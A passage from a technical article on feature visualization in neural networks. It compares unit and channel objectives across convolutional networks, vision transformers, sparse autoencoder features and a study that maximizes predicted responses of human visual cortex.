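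| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity of the shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

The paper's summary table gives slightly different averages for the human ratings, but all four people and two AI models rated EnergyDPS highest. One person rated it only slightly above MACO, at 2.90 versus 2.77. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO.

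The raters judged whether four images seemed to share a clear concept. They did not predict which new photographs would activate the feature, so the ratings can't show whether the images are more informative than dataset examples. A diffusion model can produce a clear, attractive object that is only partly relevant to the feature.

An earlier result suggests that cleaner pictures can improve prediction. In the 2023 study of nine networks, people did significantly better with optimized pictures of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though dataset examples still helped more. The improvement came from changing the network rather than constraining the image.

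Zhou, Luo and colleagues classify VITAL, a 2025 method by Gorgun and colleagues, as activation maximization with regularization, alongside MACO and the method from *Feature Visualization*. They did not measure VITAL, so the results above don't show how it compares with EnergyDPS.

### Whether natural images bring the objectives closer

A preference for natural images can reduce the difference between unit and channel pictures, but a strong enough objective can restore it. Suppose images with many copies of a pattern are 1,000 times rarer among natural images than images with one copy, and the copies raise the channel score by 2. Under the formula for $q$, the ratio of repeated images to single ones is then

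$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{1000}$$

At $\beta=1$, images with a single copy are still about 135 times as common as repeated images. The two are equally common at $\beta\approx 3.5$, and at $\beta=5$ repeated images are about 22 times as common. For a unit objective, copies outside the receptive field don't change the score, so single-copy images stay 1,000 times as common at any $\beta$. Unit and channel pictures would therefore look similar unless guidance is strong. They could differ less at any strength for textures such as grass, which often fill real photographs.

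A feature can also appear to represent different things as the strength of the guidance changes. For one DINOv3 feature, images with lower scores showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, while images with higher scores consistently contained a tennis ball. A picture made only for the highest activation would have left out the court. This fits the earlier finding that people could no longer use optimized pictures once the test photographs were less extreme.

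A diffusion model used as a natural-image constraint also fills the part of the frame outside a unit's receptive field with a plausible scene. That part has no effect on the unit, but it may make the picture look like a channel picture or a complete photograph. The scene's content depends on the diffusion model's training data. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, the average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they warn that a narrowly trained model can distort the explanation.

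## The same choice in transformers, sparse autoencoders and brain models

Vision transformers (ViTs) offer much the same choice as convolutional networks. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In ViT-B/16, a common version, the patches are 16 pixels wide and each list has 768 numbers, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of lists. Each patch corresponds to a position in a convolutional network, and each entry in the list, called a hidden dimension, corresponds to a channel. A unit objective maximizes one entry at one patch, and a channel objective maximizes the sum of that entry over all patches.

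Most ViTs also keep a list of the same length, called the class token, that belongs to no patch. The network computes its class scores from this token.

### One patch can draw on the whole image

Each block of a ViT has a feed-forward layer, which applies the same weights to every patch separately, much like a 1 × 1 filter. It also has an attention layer, which mixes information between patches. Attention gives patch $p$ a weighted average over all patches $q$:

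$$o_p=\sum_q \alpha_{pq}\,V h_q,\qquad \sum_q\alpha_{pq}=1$$

Here $h_q$ is the list for patch $q$ and $V$ is a learned matrix. The network computes the weights $\alpha_{pq}$ from the contents of the patches, and they are always greater than zero. The gradient for a unit can therefore be nonzero for every pixel, even in the first block, whereas in a convolutional network it is confined to a local receptive field.

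In a simplified case, each of the 196 patches holds a single number, and the target's activation is its own number plus the average over all patches. The gradient is then about 1.005 for the target patch and 0.005 for each of the others. If the program limits the norm of the image, the best image has 99.5 percent of its squared norm in the target patch. If the program limits only the range of values, every patch goes to the maximum, so the pattern fills the frame even though the objective is the activation of one patch. The other 195 patches then supply almost half of that activation.

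In a real ViT, the attention weights depend on the image, so gradient ascent can also raise the activation by changing which patches the target draws on. Copies of a pattern also interact, because the weights for each patch add up to 1 and a new copy that attracts attention takes some away from the rest of the image. Under a channel objective, a second copy may therefore add more or less than the first.

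ViTs are also less translation equivariant than convolutional networks. Moving the image by less than the width of a patch changes the contents of every patch, and most ViTs add a learned position embedding to each patch. The same hidden dimension can therefore respond differently to the same content at two patches, so an image that maximizes it at one patch may not represent the whole dimension.

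### Pictures from vision transformers

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used a channel objective, maximizing one hidden dimension summed over all patches. They started from random noise and took 400 steps of Adam with a penalty on total variation. At each step they used eight altered copies of the image, with shifts of up to 32 pixels, random color changes, and noise that faded out during the run. Because 32 pixels is two patches wide in ViT-B/16, a single-patch objective with the same settings would in effect have targeted a block of about 5 × 5 patches.

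Ghiasi and colleagues got different results depending on which numbers they maximized. The feed-forward layer expands each list from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies GELU (a smooth function similar to the ReLU), and compresses the list back to 768. Maximizing the expanded dimensions after the GELU gave recognizable pictures, which progressed from edges and textures in early blocks to objects in later ones. The same method gave mostly high-frequency noise for the keys, queries and values, which are the lists that attention uses. The researchers suggest that these shorter lists have to represent many more features than they have entries, so each entry mixes several.

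Although every patch can use information from the whole image, activations mostly stayed local. For example, the picture for one feature in the fifth block looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. A single-patch picture from such a block would probably center on the chosen patch, as in a convolutional network, but only because the network has learned to work locally. The study includes no single-patch pictures to confirm this.

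In the last block, by contrast, a feature for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image. In another test, Ghiasi and colleagues took the final layer, which computes class scores from the class token, and applied it to individual patches without retraining. Accuracy on ImageNet was 75.75 percent on average and 80.16 percent for the best patch, compared with 84.20 percent for the class token. Each patch in the last block therefore carries much of the information about the whole image, so unit and channel pictures should look similar there.

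One of their examples comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The picture for one feature showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the feature most also contained many copies of other objects, so it seems to respond to repetition itself. We could not have learned this from the picture alone, because maximizing a sum over patches encourages repetition whatever the feature responds to.

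Zhu and Cangelosi also treat hidden dimensions as channels and combine the activations of all tokens, but they use the lists that pass between blocks rather than the expanded ones. Their ViT-B/16 pictures, which cover blocks 1 to 5, show fine dots and stripes in the first two blocks, more structured groups in the next two, and complex patterns that span the image in the fifth. They conclude that ViTs form global representations earlier than convolutional networks do.

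These pictures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a pattern that covers the image can increase a sum over all tokens whether the feature is local or global. The activation maps that Ghiasi and colleagues recorded on photographs suggest that features stay local much longer. A better test would start from a single-patch picture, replace everything except the area around that patch with gray, and measure how much of the activation remains.

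### Sparse autoencoder features have positions too

Many channels respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of channels. In a convolutional network, the autoencoder usually works on the list of channel activations $a_{i,j}$ at one position. The value of feature $k$ there is typically

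$$f_{k,i,j}=\max(0,\;w_k\cdot a_{i,j}+b_k)$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are the same at every position. The autoencoder therefore acts like an extra layer of 1 × 1 filters, and every feature has its own activation map. A researcher again has to choose between one position and all of them. Lucent has a function for each choice: `direction_neuron` uses a single position, and `direction` uses the whole grid.

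Both functions take only a direction and leave out the bias. The bias doesn't change which image is best for a single position, as long as the feature can become active, but it can change which is best over many positions. Suppose one image gives $w_k\cdot a$ the values 6, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions, and another gives 2, 2, 2 and 2. The second image has the higher sum, 8 against 6. But with a bias of −3, the feature has a value of 3 at one position in the first image and is off everywhere in the second. Maximizing a direction over all positions can therefore favor an image that doesn't activate the feature. Including the bias and the ReLU in the objective avoids this problem.

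Three studies of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from single positions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled ten positions per image in five early layers, favoring positions with large activations. Some of the resulting features detected curves at angles that no known channel covered. One channel that responded to curves at two angles split mainly into a feature for each angle and a weaker feature for both. Gorton made the pictures with Lucent, following *Feature Visualization*, but doesn't specify whether the objective covers one position or all of them.

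Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a related model on activations at one point in an image and at the matching points in rotated and reflected versions. Its encoder takes input only from the original image, so making pictures is no harder than for an ordinary autoencoder. The pictures use each feature's encoder weights, but the paper again gives no position. Gorton used a modified copy of Lucent, and liv0617's page for that copy lists a change to `direction_neuron`, which now uses a dot product, as in the formula above. The change suggests an interest in single-position pictures but doesn't show which function produced the published ones.

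Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, in layers 4a to 4e. Bozoukov describes the Lucent pictures as very abstract but usually consistent with dataset examples, and doesn't state their objective either. The choice of objective could matter because some features seem to respond only to animals on one side of the image. If a feature responds to an animal to the left of its own position, a unit picture can show that offset. A channel picture loses it, because nearly every animal in the picture has some position to its right.

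How these studies select positions also affects the comparison. Weak activations, such as those from plain backgrounds, are rare in the training data, but an objective over the whole grid includes them. The autoencoder's features may be less reliable at those positions.

### Autoencoders trained after pooling

An autoencoder can also work on a single list for the whole image. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on ResNet-18 after the network had averaged each of its 512 last-layer channels over all positions. To picture feature $l$, Flovik maximized

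$$\phi_l(x)-\lambda_{L2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2-\lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

where $\phi_l$ is the feature's value and the other terms penalize large pixel values and total variation. The encoder in SALVE has no ReLU. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last grid has 7 × 7 positions, so

$$\phi_l(x)=b_l+w_l\cdot\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j}(x)=b_l+\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}w_l\cdot a_{i,j}(x)$$

The objective is therefore a channel objective for a mixture of channels, with every position weighted equally. For a feature associated with golf balls, the ascent turned noise into circular shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's texture. Because pooling comes first, the picture can't show whether the feature prefers one ball or many.

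Because the encoder in the formula is linear, a researcher can also recover a unit objective by applying $w_l$ at each position before averaging and maximizing the result at the center. If a ReLU followed the pooling, the values at each position would still show where the evidence comes from, but they would no longer add up to the feature's activation.

The features in SALVE can be negative as well as positive, and Flovik treats strong values of either sign as meaningful. Maximizing a feature shows only what makes it positive, so if a feature usually takes large negative values for a class, the program has to minimize it to make the corresponding picture.

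Flovik also trained an autoencoder on the class token of ViT-B/16. The class token has no grid, so no equivalent calculation recovers an activation map, and there is no option to maximize a feature at a single position.

### When the active patch is not the cause

Autoencoders trained on a ViT's patches do have activation maps, but the most active patch may be far from the content that activates the feature. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025), a feature in CLIP's ViT-L/14 was most active at a patch of bare floor. Han, Kim and Kwak traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph, and found that the feature was active only when a frowning face appeared too.

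Han and colleagues checked 100 features in each layer by hand. Such cases were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14 percent in layer 22. They acknowledge that the labels are subjective, but they also inserted image patches one at a time into a blank image. The feature's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches their tracing method had picked than when they started with the most active ones. Maximizing such a feature at the center patch does not necessarily put the important content in the center of the picture.

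Dataset examples involve a similar choice between the whole image and one patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that adding the most active patch and the most activating class to the usual whole images makes features significantly easier to interpret.

Knowing where a feature is active may not be enough to tell what it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe two features that are active on nearly the same areas, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They raise or lower a feature in a real image instead of maximizing it, then turn the altered patch lists back into a picture. They change only the patches that together hold at least 80 percent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. This is a compromise between changing one position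 and changing the whole grid, and the image determines which patches are changed.

To test the method, Gu and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3 percent with highly activating examples and 68.2 percent when GPT-5.6-Terra also saw the altered pictures. Adding examples with low activation instead raised accuracy to 73.0 percent, and using all three raised it to 74.8 percent. On ImageNet, adding the altered pictures to both kinds of example slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.9 to 76.2 percent. The altered pictures therefore helped only a little, and they seem to help most with fine distinctions.

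### Maximizing a predicted brain response

Gradient ascent can also maximize a combination of activations that predicts something outside the network. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) uses InceptionV3 to predict activity in the human visual cortex. The data came from six people who had watched two hours of movie clips during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. For each voxel, Shinkle and Lescroart fitted weights that predict its response from activations in 21 layers of the network.

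Those layers produce millions of activations per frame, so the program first pools each convolutional layer to a coarser grid. A layer with $C$ channels gets a grid $\lfloor\sqrt{5000/C}\rfloor$ positions wide, so it has at most 5,000 features. The table gives the results of this formula for four layers, with grid sizes for images 299 pixels wide.

| Layer | Channels | Original grid | Pooled grid | Features |
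|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 1a | 32 | 149 × 149 | 12 × 12 | 4,608 |
| Inception 5b | 256 | 35 × 35 | 4 × 4 | 4,096 |
| Inception 6b | 768 | 17 × 17 | 2 × 2 | 3,072 |
| Inception 7b | 2,048 | 8 × 8 | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |

Layers with more channels keep less information about location. A feature in the first layer covers a small window of positions, while a feature in Inception 7b covers a channel's whole grid. The paper doesn't specify whether the pooling uses averages or maxima, which would affect how much the objective rewards copies of a pattern within a window.

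If $f_{l,c,r}$ is the pooled activation of channel $c$ in region $r$ of layer $l$, the program maximizes

$$s(x)=\sum_{l,c,r}\beta_{l,c,r}\,f_{l,c,r}(x)$$

A unit objective would have a single nonzero weight, for one channel at one position. A channel sum would give every position in one channel the same weight. Here the weights differ between layers, channels and regions, and some are negative, so the same pattern can raise the score in one part of the image and lower it in another.

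Shinkle and Lescroart compute the weights $\beta$ by standardizing the weights that predict each voxel's response and subtracting the average over all cortical voxels, or over five chosen regions when the target is a whole region. This removes preferences that the targets share. If every region responds to high contrast but only one responds to faces, the objective for that region rewards faces and largely ignores contrast. The resulting image therefore shows what distinguishes the target from other parts of the brain, and it may not be the one with the highest predicted response.

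The pictures for single voxels matched known preferences, including those for location. For voxels in V2, an early visual area, high-contrast patches appeared in the lower right of the image for one part of the left hemisphere and in the upper left for one part of the right hemisphere. A uniform channel sum would have lost this information. The random shifts, at most about 8 pixels in images 500 pixels wide, were small enough to preserve it. Pictures for voxels in face-selective areas showed eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene-selective areas showed buildings and streets. Shinkle and Lescroart started these runs from a nearly black image because it separates the content more clearly from the background. The isolated patches therefore depend partly on the starting image as well as on the weights.

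Shinkle and Lescroart then showed people in a scanner pictures made for five whole regions. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to the pictures made for them than to those made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in the body-, face- and scene-selective regions for one participant, but only in the face-selective region for the other.

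In a further experiment, four people viewed pictures made from the average predicted responses of four others. The early visual area V3 and the regions for bodies and faces responded significantly more to the pictures made for them. The scene region also responded more to its own pictures, but the difference was not significant.

These results are direct evidence that the pictures can affect the intended part of the brain, even in people whose data was not used to make them. The experiment compared them only with pictures for other regions, so it doesn't show that optimized images work better than ordinary photographs of faces or bodies. The participants also didn't see the single-voxel pictures, in which location was clearest.
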